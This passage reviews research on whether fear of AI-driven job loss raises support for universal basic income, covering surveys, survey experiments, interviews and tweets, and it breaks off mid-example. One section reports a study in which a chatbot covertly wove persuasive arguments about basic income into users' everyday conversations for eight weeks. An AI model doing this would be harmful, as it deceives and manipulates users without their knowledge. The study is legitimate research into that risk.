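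The gaps in the table are more informative than the levels. The OECD's *More Effective Social Protection for Stronger Economic Growth*, which summarises the 2024 survey, reports that over 70% of respondents want more public investment in retraining and higher education, which is higher than the level for either group in the table. This may be partly because the OECD's figure includes people without jobs, while the models describe a typical worker.

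### Income, deservingness and existing benefits

Other characteristics in the OECD data also predict which remedy people choose, including two attitudes to the welfare state. The OECD asked whether many people receive public benefits "without deserving them", and whether the government should do more for respondents' economic and social security.

| Characteristic | UBI | Unemployment benefits | Robot tax | Retraining |
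|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | less support | less support | no clear link | more support |
| Thinks many claimants are undeserving | less support | less support | more support | more support |
| Thinks government should do more | more support | more support | more support | more support |
| More education | no clear link | more support | no clear link | more support |

People who think many claimants are undeserving reject the two policies that pay people who are out of work, but favour the two that might keep people in work. Workers who are equally afraid of AI may therefore want different things from the government, depending on what they think of people on benefits.

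High earners may expect to lose more in taxes than they would receive from UBI. They may also feel better able to cope with losing a job, which would fit their preference for retraining.

Wanting the government to do more predicts support for all four policies, most strongly for unemployment benefits, where it multiplies the odds of support by about 2.5. This is unsurprising, because people who want more government help in general will tend to support many kinds of it. The models do not include party or left–right ideology, so these two attitudes may partly reflect political differences.

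Among workers who fear AI, support for UBI and for better unemployment benefits is lower in countries that spend a larger share of national income on social programmes. Perhaps workers there feel that they already have protection, or worry that a new scheme would replace it. Support for robot taxes among fearful workers is high regardless of how much their country spends. With only 27 countries, though, it is hard to separate the effect of spending from other differences between countries such as Denmark and Mexico.

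### Routine jobs and basic income in Europe

Studies of objective risk have produced a different result. *Automation and the future of the welfare state* (Dermont and Weisstanner, 2020) used responses from 21 countries in the 2016–17 European Social Survey. The question described a monthly payment to everyone that covers essential living costs, replaces many other benefits and is "paid for by taxes". Respondents chose one of four answers, from strongly against to strongly in favour.

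Dermont and Weisstanner scored each respondent's occupation for routine task intensity, which measures how much of the work consists of repetitive tasks that a computer could do by following explicit rules. They did not rely on respondents saying whether they feared automation. They controlled for household income, education, gender, age, union membership, religiosity and unemployment, as well as each country's social spending and unemployment rate.

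Dermont and Weisstanner first found that people in routine jobs were more likely to want the government to reduce income differences, as Thewissen and Rueda had found earlier. They then ran the same model for UBI and found a slightly negative link that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Other occupation-based estimates of automation risk also show no link to support for UBI in this survey.

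People in routine jobs apparently favour redistribution more than others do, but not UBI. The null result for UBI can't be explained by the routine score being too crude to predict opinions, because the same score predicted support for redistribution. The estimates for UBI were also about as precise as those for redistribution, so a link of similar size would probably have shown up.

One reason may be what the question said would happen to other benefits. Routine jobs are concentrated in the middle of the pay scale, and workers there may have unemployment insurance that pays more than a flat basic income would, so a scheme that replaces many benefits could leave them worse off. The OECD question did not say that UBI would replace anything, so some of the difference between the two surveys could come from the wording rather than from how researchers measured risk.

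Dermont and Weisstanner put more weight on culture. Younger and more educated respondents were more favourable to UBI but less favourable to reducing income differences, and union members supported redistribution much more than UBI. UBI's supporters therefore differ in part from the traditional supporters of the welfare state. In the 2024 OECD data, however, education had no clear link to support for UBI, so its effect may depend on the period or the question.

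Most respondents also lacked strong opinions about UBI. About 7% did not know what they thought of it, and most of the others chose neither of the two strong answers. Even in Switzerland, where interviews began three months after a referendum on basic income, few people felt strongly. Workers in routine jobs may not have connected the policy with their own situation.

Unemployed people supported basic income much more than people in work did. Losing a job may therefore change people's minds in a way that having an automatable one does not. But the survey questioned each person only once, so it cannot rule out that those who became unemployed already differed from other workers.

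### What workers expect and what experts expect

Only a study that measures both kinds of risk in the same people can compare them directly. Haglin, Jordan and Ferguson did this in *They're Coming for You!* with 3,600 Americans recruited in November 2019 through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. The sample was not nationally representative. The main analyses cover about 2,100 employed respondents who named their occupation.

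Respondents were asked how likely they thought it was that robots or computers would replace various jobs, including their own, in their lifetime. The researchers then matched each person's occupation to a 2017 rating by the consulting firm McKinsey, based on how much working time in that sector was spent on tasks machines could do.

Workers' fears of automation were almost unrelated to the threat to their occupations. On a four-point scale of perceived likelihood, workers in high-threat occupations scored only 0.15 points higher than those in low-threat ones, and those in medium-threat occupations scored about the same. The model explained 0.3% of the variation in workers' fears. Food service workers, whom McKinsey considered the most exposed, averaged 2.3, between "not very likely" and "somewhat likely".

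The respondents knew something about automation, so ignorance does not explain this. They rated fast food workers as highly exposed, and nurses and politicians as fairly safe, much as the experts did. Their judgements differed from the experts' mainly about their own jobs. Some may have been too optimistic, but others may have known things about their own workplace that an industry average leaves out.

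Fear predicted support for UBI, but the expert rating did not. Each step up the four-point fear scale was associated with about 0.26 points more support on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (strong). The link was much stronger among Republicans than Democrats. The coefficients that Haglin and colleagues report imply the following average levels of support.

| Expert-rated threat to occupation | Republicans who think automation of their job "not at all likely" | Republicans who think it "very likely" | Democrats who think it "not at all likely" | Democrats who think it "very likely" |
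|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Medium | 1.9 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| High | 2.2 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.0 |

In both low-threat and high-threat occupations, the most fearful Republicans supported basic income less than the least fearful Democrats did. Party therefore predicted support better than fear did. Fear made less difference among Democrats, perhaps partly because their support was already near the top of the scale.

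The exception is the two-point rise among Republicans in medium-threat occupations. Haglin and colleagues note that most of this group worked in business and finance. It would be risky to rely heavily on this result, because the whole Republican sample had only about 700 people and there is no obvious reason why a medium threat of automation should matter more than a high one.

The link between fear and support remained after further controls, including ideology, income, education and how economically vulnerable people felt. It fell to about 0.20 points per step overall, 0.28 for Republicans and 0.10 for Democrats. This is better evidence than the OECD data that political differences do not explain the whole link. With the same controls, workers in medium-threat jobs were slightly more supportive of UBI than those in low-threat jobs, but workers in high-threat jobs were not. If exposure to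 automation itself increased support, the high-threat group should have been the most supportive.

The survey predates ChatGPT and the pandemic payments to American households. McKinsey's 2017 ratings listed predictable physical work as the most exposed to automation, whereas current AI systems write software and reports. Haglin and colleagues offer their results as a baseline for later comparison, and the size of the link in 2019 may be a poor guide to its size now.

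### Concern about other people's jobs

People who feel their own jobs are safe may still support UBI because AI threatens other people's jobs. *Policy interventions for the future of work* (Churchill, Vromen and Ruppanner, 2025) examined this possibility using a survey of 1,035 Australians that YouGov conducted in May 2022. Respondents said how likely it was that technology or people working through digital platforms would replace "some jobs" in the next five years. The questions did not mention respondents' own jobs.

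Respondents who expected more job displacement were more supportive of a basic income. For each one-point rise in this belief, support rose by 0.23 points on a five-point scale according to the article's text, but by 0.31 according to its table. These respondents were also more supportive of robot taxes and training, so a general wish for the government to act could explain the pattern.

However, the policy was a basic income "for workers facing possible job loss", not a universal one, which may be why 70% of respondents supported it while only 43% supported a robot tax. The result is good evidence that people who expect job losses want to help those affected, but weak evidence that they want to give everyone a basic income.

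The study also does not show that concern for society matters more than self-interest. Churchill and colleagues did not include people's own perceived risk in their models, and a worker who expects AI to replace some jobs may well be thinking of her own. To separate the two motives, researchers would need to compare people who are equally worried about themselves but differ in how worried they are about others. In the University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government*, an article on a separate study from 2023, the researcher Matthias Haslberger says that self-interest is powerful but that people consider other things too.

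### Why fear and exposure give different answers

The simplest explanation is that exposure can influence opinions only if people notice it. Haglin and colleagues found that workers in high-threat occupations were 0.15 points more fearful, and that each point of fear was associated with 0.26 points more support for UBI. Multiplying these gives an expected difference in support of 0.04 points on a five-point scale, far too small for most surveys to detect. Even if fear increases support, a study that looks only at occupations could easily find no effect.

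Occupational scores are also imprecise. Busemeyer and colleagues point out that the commonly used routine score assigns the same risk to everyone in a broad occupational group, although employers and countries differ in how fast they adopt technology. Dermont and Weisstanner acknowledge that their measure derives from an American dictionary of occupations from the late 1970s. The measure captures the risk from software that follows rules, so it misses much of the threat that AI now poses to lawyers, designers and programmers. Such errors usually make a link look weaker than it is.

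Fear of automation is itself an attitude, and a gloomy person may expect to lose her job, distrust employers and want more government protection whatever her occupation. In the 2020 OECD survey, workers who expected a machine to replace them also tended to expect to be replaced by someone on an internet platform, or to lose out to people with better technical skills. The answers were similar enough for Busemeyer and colleagues to combine them into one scale. A question about AI may therefore measure general insecurity at work as much as a judgement about AI.

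The choice of measure does not explain all the disagreement. Churchill and colleagues describe two studies that found no clear link between subjective risk and support for basic income. Busemeyer and Tober (2023) found a positive but not statistically significant relationship. In Weisstanner (2025), a German study of decision-makers in firms, people who saw a greater risk from AI wanted more redistribution but were no more likely to want a basic income. Left-wing views did predict support for basic income. The five-point gap in the 2024 OECD data is small enough that a smaller survey might well miss it.

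### Whether fear is the cause

Even a reliable link between fear of automation and support for UBI would not show that fear causes support, because the influence could run the other way. Someone who already likes UBI may pay attention to predictions of mass unemployment because they strengthen the case for it, and then apply them to her own job. Churchill and colleagues accept that people who favour redistribution may see technology as more threatening for that reason. People could also adopt both views at once, as Andrew Yang's supporters may have done, since his campaign presented UBI as the remedy for automation.

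Kirkpatrick and Hmielowski (2025), in *Automation and Support for a Universal Basic Income*, propose that awareness of automation makes people anxious about it, and that this anxiety increases their support for UBI. In US data from Pew Research Center, people who were more aware of automation were more anxious about it, and more anxious people were more supportive of UBI. The link between awareness and anxiety was stronger among people with lower incomes and less education. Among low-income respondents, average anxiety rose from 1.64 for those who had given the issue no attention to 2.02 for those who had given it a lot. Among high-income respondents, it rose only from 1.79 to 1.89, a difference that could be due to chance.

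The chain is plausible, since news about automation is more alarming to someone without savings, but the order of its steps is an assumption. A cashier who already worries about her job has a good reason to read about self-service tills, so the anxiety could come before the reading and produce the same correlations.

A third factor could also cause both fear of automation and support for UBI. Controlling for such factors reduces this risk, and the link in Haglin and colleagues' data fell by roughly a quarter when they added controls. Some of the remaining link may reflect things they did not measure, such as distrust of employers, so the true effect could be smaller than the adjusted figure. It could also be larger, because controls can remove part of the effect itself. If fear of automation makes people feel economically vulnerable, and feeling vulnerable leads them to support UBI, then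 holding vulnerability constant hides that part of the effect.

The OECD data also cannot show that the spread of AI has moved opinion toward UBI, because the question about AI replacing the respondent's own job was new in 2024. Researchers could learn more by surveying the same workers before and after their employers introduce AI. A quicker method is to randomly assign some respondents to read about the threat to jobs, so that their politics and general outlook do not affect who reads it.

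## Survey experiments: whether news about automation changes minds

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly choose which respondents see a message and then ask everyone the same questions. Suppose a computer randomly picks half of 2,000 people to read an article predicting mass layoffs. The two halves start with nearly the same mix of incomes, parties and temperaments, and of traits that nobody measured. If the readers then favour UBI more than the others do, by more than chance would explain, the article caused the difference. Random assignment solves the main problem with comparing workers who fear automation to those who don't, which is that the two groups may also differ in politics.

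However, an experiment measures the effect of reading a message, which is not the same as the effect of believing it. Someone can read that AI will take her job in 2030 and not believe it. So it matters whether a message changed respondents' expectations as well as their policy preferences.

Researchers have tried several kinds of message. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) summarises an experiment by political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who gave Americans different dates for when AI would threaten jobs. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) used speeches by an imaginary politician. *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (Golin and Rauh, 2022) gave workers a figure for the risk in their own occupation. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2022) tried reassuring news, while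 *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) had people work with ChatGPT instead.

| Experiment | Respondents | What some of them received | Was UBI an outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menon and Zhang, March 2024 | 2,440 US adults | A forecast that AI able to replace workers in many professions will arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060 | Yes, as one of several policies |
| Battiston and colleagues, Oct.–Nov. 2024 | 11,418 adults in the US, Germany and Italy | An optimistic, pessimistic or balanced speech about AI and automation | Only in a group of four policies |
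| Golin and Rauh, March–April 2022 | 4,284 US workers and jobseekers aged 24–54 | The average risk that people in their occupation saw of losing their jobs to automation | The preferred amount, but not support |
| Arntz and colleagues, Feb.–March 2019 | 5,147 workers and jobseekers in the US and Germany | Research finding that robots had not reduced total employment, or that they had reduced the share of low-skilled workers | Not singled out; the summary of results covers policy demand in general |
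| Haslberger and colleagues, July 2023 | 1,041 UK adults with ChatGPT accounts | Encouragement to use ChatGPT for three work tasks | No |

### Forecasts and speeches

Menon and Zhang showed respondents forecasts of when experts expected machine learning and robotics to replace people in jobs from software engineering to nursing. A control group saw no date. Taken together, the forecasts made respondents modestly more worried about unemployment caused by technology, but did not meaningfully change their support for UBI or retraining.

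Forecasting an earlier date did not make the threat much more alarming. Only the forecast for 2060 significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. The researchers suggest that it may have seemed more credible than a claim that disruption was imminent. That is plausible, since respondents in March 2024 could doubt, from what they saw at work, that machines would take over within two years.

UC Merced gives no effect sizes, but the sample size indicates what the experiment could have detected. If the four groups were equal, each had about 610 people. The margin of error for comparing everyone who read a forecast with the control group would then be nearly five percentage points for a policy that half the public supports. The result makes a ten-point jump in support for UBI very unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a rise of two or three points.

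Battiston and colleagues had a much larger sample. Their pessimistic speech predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The optimistic one predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. The balanced speech combined the two, and none of the three mentioned UBI.

In the control group, 64% said politicians should intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic speech raised this share by 6.7 percentage points, an increase so large that chance alone would produce it less than once in a thousand times (p < 0.001). The balanced speech raised it by 4.0 points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

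Respondents then ticked the policies they preferred on a list of nine. One was a universal income that would guarantee "all citizens or families an income sufficient to live on", a description that also fits a top-up for the poor. Battiston and colleagues report support for it only as part of a group with minimum wages, lower taxes on labour and higher unemployment benefits. Among the 10,877 respondents who passed an attention check, the pessimistic speech raised support for this group by 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 4), and the optimistic speech raised it by the same amount.

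If fear of job loss had caused the increase, good news about jobs should not have had the same effect. Reading any speech on the subject may have led people to think about it more and tick more boxes, since support for education and for constraints on technology companies also rose after all three speeches. The increase could also reflect differences between the groups. Respondents who read a speech had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue, and some gave up. Those who remained were somewhat less likely than the control group to have low incomes. But the results were slightly stronger when the researchers weighted the groups to match, so this probably isn't the main reason.

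The direction of the message did affect support for a tax on robots, which was higher after the pessimistic speech than after the optimistic one (p < 0.001). This agrees with the OECD survey, where fear of AI was much more closely linked to support for robot taxes than to support for UBI.

About two months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again and found no differences between the groups in demand for intervention or in support for any policy. A follow-up of this size would probably have detected the pessimistic speech's original 6.7-point effect on demand for intervention, so that effect had probably faded at least in part. An effect of under three points could have persisted undetected.

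### News about a worker's own occupation

People who hear a speech about the economy can assume that the threat is to someone else. Golin and Rauh instead tested the effect of information about workers' own occupations. They asked workers how likely they were to lose their jobs to automation within ten years, and the average answer was about 35%. They then showed half of the respondents a risk figure for their occupation next to their own estimate, in red if the figure was higher and in green if it was lower.

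Each figure was the average guess of workers in that occupation in a 2020 survey. Some respondents read that the figures came from economists at Oxford, who had analysed that survey, and others that they came from people in similar jobs. The stated source made no statistically significant difference.

Golin and Rauh asked respondents how much everyone should receive if a UBI replaced all existing transfer programmes, rather than whether they wanted a UBI. Opponents of the policy could therefore answer too. The average in the control group was about $3,200 a month, more than three times what Andrew Yang proposed. Workers whose occupation's figure was up to 50 points above their own estimate raised their preferred amount by 24 log points, or about 27%. Workers who received even worse news raised it by 77 log points, which would mean that it more than doubled.

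The researchers calculated that last figure by adding one dollar to each amount and taking the logarithm, so a move from nothing to $1,000 counts for far more than a move from $1,000 to $2,000. The result would also have been about 77 log points if 11% of the workers with the worst news had switched from zero to $1,000 and nobody else had changed their answer. The news may have persuaded a minority to accept some payment without changing the amount most people preferred.

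The experiment also shows that a correlation can be much larger than the effect of a message. Golin and Rauh combined the UBI amount with preferred taxes, unemployment benefits and early retirement into one index of redistribution. Workers who were certain of losing their jobs to automation scored 0.87 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) higher on it than otherwise similar workers who saw no risk. News that was worse than a worker's own estimate by the same 100 percentage points raised the score by 0.22 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.43. The text of the paper gives this effect as 0.34, which matches the separate estimate for workers with the worst news.

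The gap between 0.87 and 0.22 has two possible explanations. Most of the correlation may come from other differences between workers who fear automation and those who don't. Or workers may have only partly believed the news. If a worker who put her own risk at 10% reads that the figure for her occupation is 60% and raises her estimate to 22%, she has moved only about a quarter of the way to the reported figure. The effect of fear itself could then be as large as the correlation suggests.

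The experiment also randomized who received a figure, but not whether it was good or bad news. Only workers who started with a low estimate could receive very bad news, so the large effects are evidence about fairly confident workers. Those who were already frightened might have reacted differently.

Other researchers who made the threat personal found less effect. According to Haslberger and colleagues, Zhang's earlier *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022) reports a series of studies in which information about automation changed beliefs about the risk but not policy preferences, whether the information was general or specific to the respondent's job. They do not single out UBI. Haslberger and colleagues also describe an experiment in Spain by Gallego and colleagues (2022), in which information about technological risks raised support for slowing technological change but not for compensating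 those who lose from it.

Battiston and colleagues report that Anelli and colleagues (2025) showed workers videos of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for traditional redistribution. In both experiments, people who saw a threat turned to policies that might stop it. Similarly, respondents in Golin and Rauh's survey who received bad news became more likely to say they would join a union, but no more likely to plan to retrain.

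### Reassurance and first-hand use

If people want more government help because they fear automation, reducing that fear should lower the demand. Arntz and colleagues tested this by telling some respondents that new technologies also create jobs and that a study of several countries had found no overall job losses from robots. The message reduced concern about rising unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations on average. News that robots harm low-skilled workers had little effect, probably because around 90% of respondents already expected automation to affect people unequally.

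Concern about unemployment fell mainly among people who were pessimistic about technology, yet they wanted as much policy intervention as before. Optimists wanted less, while people with neutral views wanted slightly more. Arntz and colleagues suggest that this is because the same message affected different worries in different people, with concerns about their own jobs and about inequality changing more among the less pessimistic. The average effect can therefore be near zero even when groups change their views in opposite directions.

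To let people see for themselves what AI can do, Haslberger and colleagues encouraged 504 respondents to use ChatGPT for three tasks and asked another 537 to work without it. The tasks were to improve a badly written email, judge the persuasiveness of two opposing texts and answer questions about a difficult passage.

Using ChatGPT did not make people more afraid for their jobs. In the control group, 19% thought that AI, software or a robot was likely to replace their job within five years. Among people who had used ChatGPT, the share was 2.7 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval from 7 points lower to 2 points higher). They were also 10 percentage points less likely to see AI as a serious threat to humanity, but they wanted the government to do more for workers.

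| Outcome | Effect of using ChatGPT | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Government should ensure training for all who want it (5-point scale) | +0.21 | 0.09 to 0.33 |
| Government should ensure a job for all who want one (5-point scale) | +0.14 | −0.01 to 0.29 |
| Government should ensure a reasonable living standard for the unemployed (5-point scale) | +0.13 | −0.01 to 0.27 |
| Political position, where higher is further right (11-point scale) | −0.33 | −0.59 to −0.06 |

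Only the first and last of these effects are statistically significant at the 5% level. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that users expected to benefit from AI themselves but became more concerned about others who might not. This interpretation is reasonable, but they did not preregister it as a hypothesis or ask respondents whom they were worried about.

The two opposing texts were arguments for and against UBI. Everyone read them, but only the ChatGPT group could ask ChatGPT to assess the arguments. Some of the shift to the left may therefore come from what ChatGPT wrote about a welfare policy rather than from the experience of using AI at work. Asking participants about UBI afterwards would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the researchers did not do so.

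The averages also depend on the mix of men and women in the sample. Support for the unemployed rose by about 0.3 points among men and fell by about as much among women, and two-thirds of the respondents were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall effect on this question might have disappeared.

### Arguments about UBI itself

In all these experiments, respondents had to work out for themselves whether automation is a reason to support UBI. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the effect of arguing about the policy directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for ordinary purposes. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

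Over eight weeks, one group's chatbot slipped arguments against each user's view of UBI into conversations where they fit naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds about UBI. The researchers measured support with three questions, including one about a payment of $1,500 a month.

| Type of persuasion | Shift toward the side argued, in standard deviations (95% interval) | Shift on the $1,500 payment, in percentage points (95% interval) |
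|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert mentions | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 1 (−2 to 4) |
| One open conversation | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) | 21 (17 to 25) |

An effect of 21 points is very large for a political message, but part of it may not be real persuasion. Participants answered the UBI questions just before and just after a conversation whose purpose was obvious, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The effect may also have faded. In a side experiment about social media, Velez and colleagues found an effect of 0.17 standard deviations that had shrunk to 0.10 three weeks later. They did not do a similar follow-up on the UBI questions.

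The open conversation moved UBI's supporters by 0.42 standard deviations and its opponents by 0.22. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, but it should worry campaigners for UBI, because the kind of support that polls record may be easier to weaken through argument than opposition is.

Velez and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Tappin and colleagues, who compared randomly chosen messages with messages optimised for their audience. Even the randomly chosen messages changed opinions of UBI, whereas only the optimised ones clearly changed opinions of an immigration policy.

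### Why news about automation has so little effect

Part of the reason seems to be that the messages are too weak. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, worry rose only modestly, so a large gain in support for a policy that depends on worry would have been surprising. In Haglin and colleagues' survey, the link between fear and support was also too weak for a small rise in fear to change support noticeably.

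The chatbot experiment also suggests that brief messages do little, even when repeated. In a typical conversation, the covert chatbot used 54 words on UBI, compared with 212 for the open one, and 40% of the people assigned to the covert chatbot never saw it mention UBI. Participants whose habits gave it more chances to bring up UBI had more than twice as many persuasive conversations with it as those whose habits gave it few, but they were no more persuaded.

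Weak messages are only part of the explanation. Zhang, Arntz and colleagues, and Gallego and colleagues all describe messages that changed beliefs or other policy preferences without generally raising support for compensation. When Battiston and colleagues looked only at respondents who had made fewer than three mistakes in the questions about the speeches, the effects roughly doubled, as they should if inattention had diluted them. Among these respondents, the pessimistic speech raised support for the redistributive policies by 5.9 points and the optimistic one by 5.0, so bad news was still not clearly more effective than good news.

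Support for UBI may also fail to rise because people think automation will hit other workers. The experiments offer evidence that people believe this. Battiston and colleagues' speeches did not significantly change how likely respondents thought they were to lose their own jobs, even though the pessimistic one made them more eager for politicians to act. But this belief can't alone explain why support fails to rise, because concern for others can also be a reason to support UBI. Making the threat personal had mixed results. It raised the preferred size of a UBI in Golin and Rauh's experiment but did not increase support for redistribution in Anelli and colleagues' experiment.

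No message would change views of welfare much if they were already settled, but views of UBI do not seem to be, since the open conversation shifted them by 21 points in a few minutes. Velez and colleagues chose the policy because they expected few Americans to have firm views on it, and the large share of AP-NORC's respondents who neither favoured nor opposed it suggests they were right. Settled views of government or technology may still matter, because people who already trust or distrust either one can draw opposite conclusions from the same news, as the optimists and neutral respondents did in Arntz and colleagues' experiment.

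The evidence best fits a weak link between believing that automation threatens jobs and supporting UBI. Someone who becomes convinced that AI will destroy jobs can respond by wanting a robot tax, regulation, a union or just some action from politicians. That person becomes more supportive of UBI only if they also think that the lost jobs won't return, that the state should replace the income and that everyone should receive it. A forecast of job losses covers none of these points, whereas a conversation about UBI can address each of them. No study has yet tested this properly by randomly assigning people to receive only the forecast, only the case for UBI, or both.

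### A message compared with losing a job

The experiments can't show how people usually react to losing a job, because respondents only read forecasts about automation. A worker who loses her job has months without a wage and may have to apply for benefits, perhaps for the first time. The experience could convince her that unconditional cash is better than means tests and job-search rules. In the European survey that Dermont and Weisstanner analysed, unemployed people supported basic income much more than employed people did. But the worker might equally want her old job back and resent being offered a cheque.

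The messages also identified automation as the cause of job losses. In real life, workers who lose their jobs to automation may not know that it was the cause. If they don't, they have no reason to connect the loss with a policy meant to deal with automation. Haslberger and colleagues cite research suggesting that some workers blame trade or immigration instead. They also cite several studies in which those who lose most from technological change turn to the populist right.

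Such an experiment also changes only what one person reads, not what happens around them. If many people lost their jobs at once, their relatives and neighbours would notice, parties and unions would propose remedies, and voters would repeatedly hear arguments for and against UBI. The open conversation suggests that such arguments could raise or lower support for UBI more than the news itself does.

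The experiments with news about automation are also limited by their dates, since they took place between 2019 and 2024. About two-thirds of the job cuts that US employers have attributed to AI since 2023 came in the first eleven months of 2026. Respondents who doubted a forecast in March 2024 might find the same text more believable now.

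## Interviews, open answers and tweets: the arguments people give

Many people who expect AI to destroy jobs still don't want UBI, and polls and experiments rarely record why. Someone who opposes it may dislike higher taxes, expect their neighbours to stop working or fear losing a disability benefit. Researchers look for these reasons by interviewing people, asking survey respondents to answer in their own words or reading what people write online.

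Interviews, open answers and tweets can include points that no researcher thought to ask about. Gielens, Roosma and Achterberg (2024), in *More than a Free Lunch*, warn that surveys built only on expert knowledge may overlook parts of the debate, or even create preferences that respondents did not already have. People who speak freely also attach conditions to their views, such as supporting UBI only during retraining, which a yes-or-no question cannot record.

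Interviews and tweets cannot show what percentage of a population holds a view, because the few dozen people in an interview study are rarely a random sample and people who tweet select themselves. It is also unclear why someone leaves a subject out. A person who never mentions taxes may be happy to pay them, or may just have been talking about something else.

### Five collections of reasons

Two of the studies below used interviews. *An unconditional basic income* (Rossetti, Roosma and colleagues) examines how Dutch citizens justify their opinions about UBI and work requirements. *The attitudes of young citizens in higher education towards universal basic income* (Herke and Vicsek, 2022) reports what Hungarian students thought about UBI in a future with mass unemployment. Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026) reports written answers from American voters.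 The other two used tweets from the same three days. *More than a Free Lunch* lists the arguments in them, and *Between left and right* (Gielens, Roosma and Achterberg, 2023) examines which users agreed with each other.

| Study | Whose words | What prompted them |
|---|---|---|
| Rossetti and colleagues | Dutch citizens in Tilburg, 2018–2019 | In-depth interviews about UBI and work requirements |
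| Herke and Vicsek | 30 master's students in Budapest, spring 2020, none in technical subjects | A scenario set in 2060, in which robots and AI do many jobs and unemployment is high |
| Change Research | Nearly 1,000 of the 2,702 registered voters in a survey, April 2026 | A question about how people should earn a living and find purpose if AI does more of the work |
| Gielens and colleagues, content analysis | 5,687 Dutch tweets, 2014–2015 | Two television documentaries about UBI and the announcement of local experiments |
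| Gielens and colleagues, network analysis | 1,369 users who sent 5,128 of these tweets | The same three events |

For the content analysis, coders read the tweets and assigned each one up to three categories. They found 55 arguments, and could identify none in 34% of the tweets. Two coders agreed on 96.7% of labels in a test sample, but their average agreement after correcting for chance was only 0.43, where 1 is perfect. The list of arguments is therefore more reliable than the count of how often each occurred. The researchers also caution that the political left is somewhat overrepresented on Dutch Twitter, and that people who debate politics there are more often male and highly educated.

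The network analysis linked users who took the same side on the same arguments, and an algorithm then sorted them into groups that mostly agreed. The largest groups contained 511 proponents, 418 opponents and 295 people who mainly promoted experiments with UBI. The larger number of proponents is weak evidence of Dutch opinion, because two of the three days studied followed documentaries that argued for the policy.

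It is also hard to estimate support for UBI from Change Research's results. Democrats mentioned UBI about seven times as often as Republicans, but the pollster does not give the two percentages, which could be 7% and 1% or 35% and 5%. The question also asked what people should do, not what the government should do, so some supporters of UBI may have had no reason to mention it.

In the Hungarian interviews, many students at first supported UBI for the society in the scenario but changed their minds as they explained their views, and most ended up rejecting it. In the European Social Survey, 69% of Hungarians had supported UBI, one of the highest shares in Europe, and Herke and Vicsek used the same definition of UBI in their interviews. The results may differ because surveys capture people's first reactions, while interviews capture what they think after explaining their reasons. But the 30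 students don't represent Hungary's population, and asking people for reasons may itself make them more critical.

### Whether the jobs will disappear

The argument that machines will leave too few jobs was the least common of the four main controversies in the Dutch tweets, behind redistribution, work requirements and the efficiency of the welfare state. The documentaries relied heavily on automation to make their case, so viewers apparently took up the proposal more readily than this argument for it.

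Those who did use the argument said that most welfare systems assume nearly everyone can find work, so they would fail if full employment became impossible. They also said that people without jobs would no longer be to blame for their situation, which would remove a common objection to supporting them.

Opponents mostly denied that mass unemployment would come. One Dutch user said that people had been predicting the end of work for centuries. The Hungarian students expected new kinds of jobs to appear, as they had after earlier inventions, and thought their own occupations were more or less safe for 20 to 30 years. American voters from both parties told Change Research that workers had adapted to new technology before. The most common theme in their answers was work that needs human contact, such as nursing and teaching, while Republicans most often recommended skilled trades.

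Earlier predictions were wrong about total employment, but a worker who loses her job at 55 gains little from jobs that appear when she is 70. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites evidence that displaced workers have suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. This is a good reason to support them, but temporary payments would be enough. A permanent payment to everyone seems necessary only if there is a lasting shortage of work. Some of the students made this distinction, accepting a basic income for people who were learning a new profession but not for life.

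The students' doubts also raise a problem for pollsters. When Herke and Vicsek told them to imagine high unemployment caused by robots, many did not accept that jobs might be unavailable and said the government should create them. Respondents to Pew's 2017 question about robots and computers may have resisted its premise in the same way, in which case their answers partly reflect the future they expected rather than the one Pew described.

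### Sharing what machines produce

Some people want UBI because they think everyone should benefit from what machines produce. This argument does not depend on mass unemployment, since AI could make its owners much richer while most people kept their jobs. One Democrat in the Change Research survey suggested calling the payment an AI dividend. Another wanted companies to contribute to a UBI fund for every job they replace. A Republican woman also wrote that the savings must not end up in a few hands, though she did not propose UBI.

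Herke and Vicsek report that experts have argued the public has a claim to this money because taxpayers have contributed to technological development for generations, and because consumers do unpaid work for AI companies by testing their products and giving feedback. The students hardly used such arguments. Only those who imagined robots doing all the work thought of UBI as a way to distribute the profits.

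A critic can accept that the public deserves a share of common wealth and still reject UBI, because a government could use the money to fund hospitals or cut taxes instead. Supporters can reply that cash reaches everybody and lets each person decide what to buy. Unlike arguments based on poverty or job loss, the common-wealth argument also gives a reason to pay the rich, just as a company pays a dividend to every shareholder.

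### Whether basic income would slow automation

Some people may hope that UBI will protect jobs as well as replace lost income. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas built a mathematical model to examine which policies would stop firms from automating too much. In their model, workers are also customers, so a firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps all the savings on wages, but the worker's reduced spending hurts every firm that sells to her.

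The following example uses values with which they illustrate the model, converted into dollars:

1. A task costs $100 when a worker does it and $30 when AI does it, so automating it saves the firm $70.
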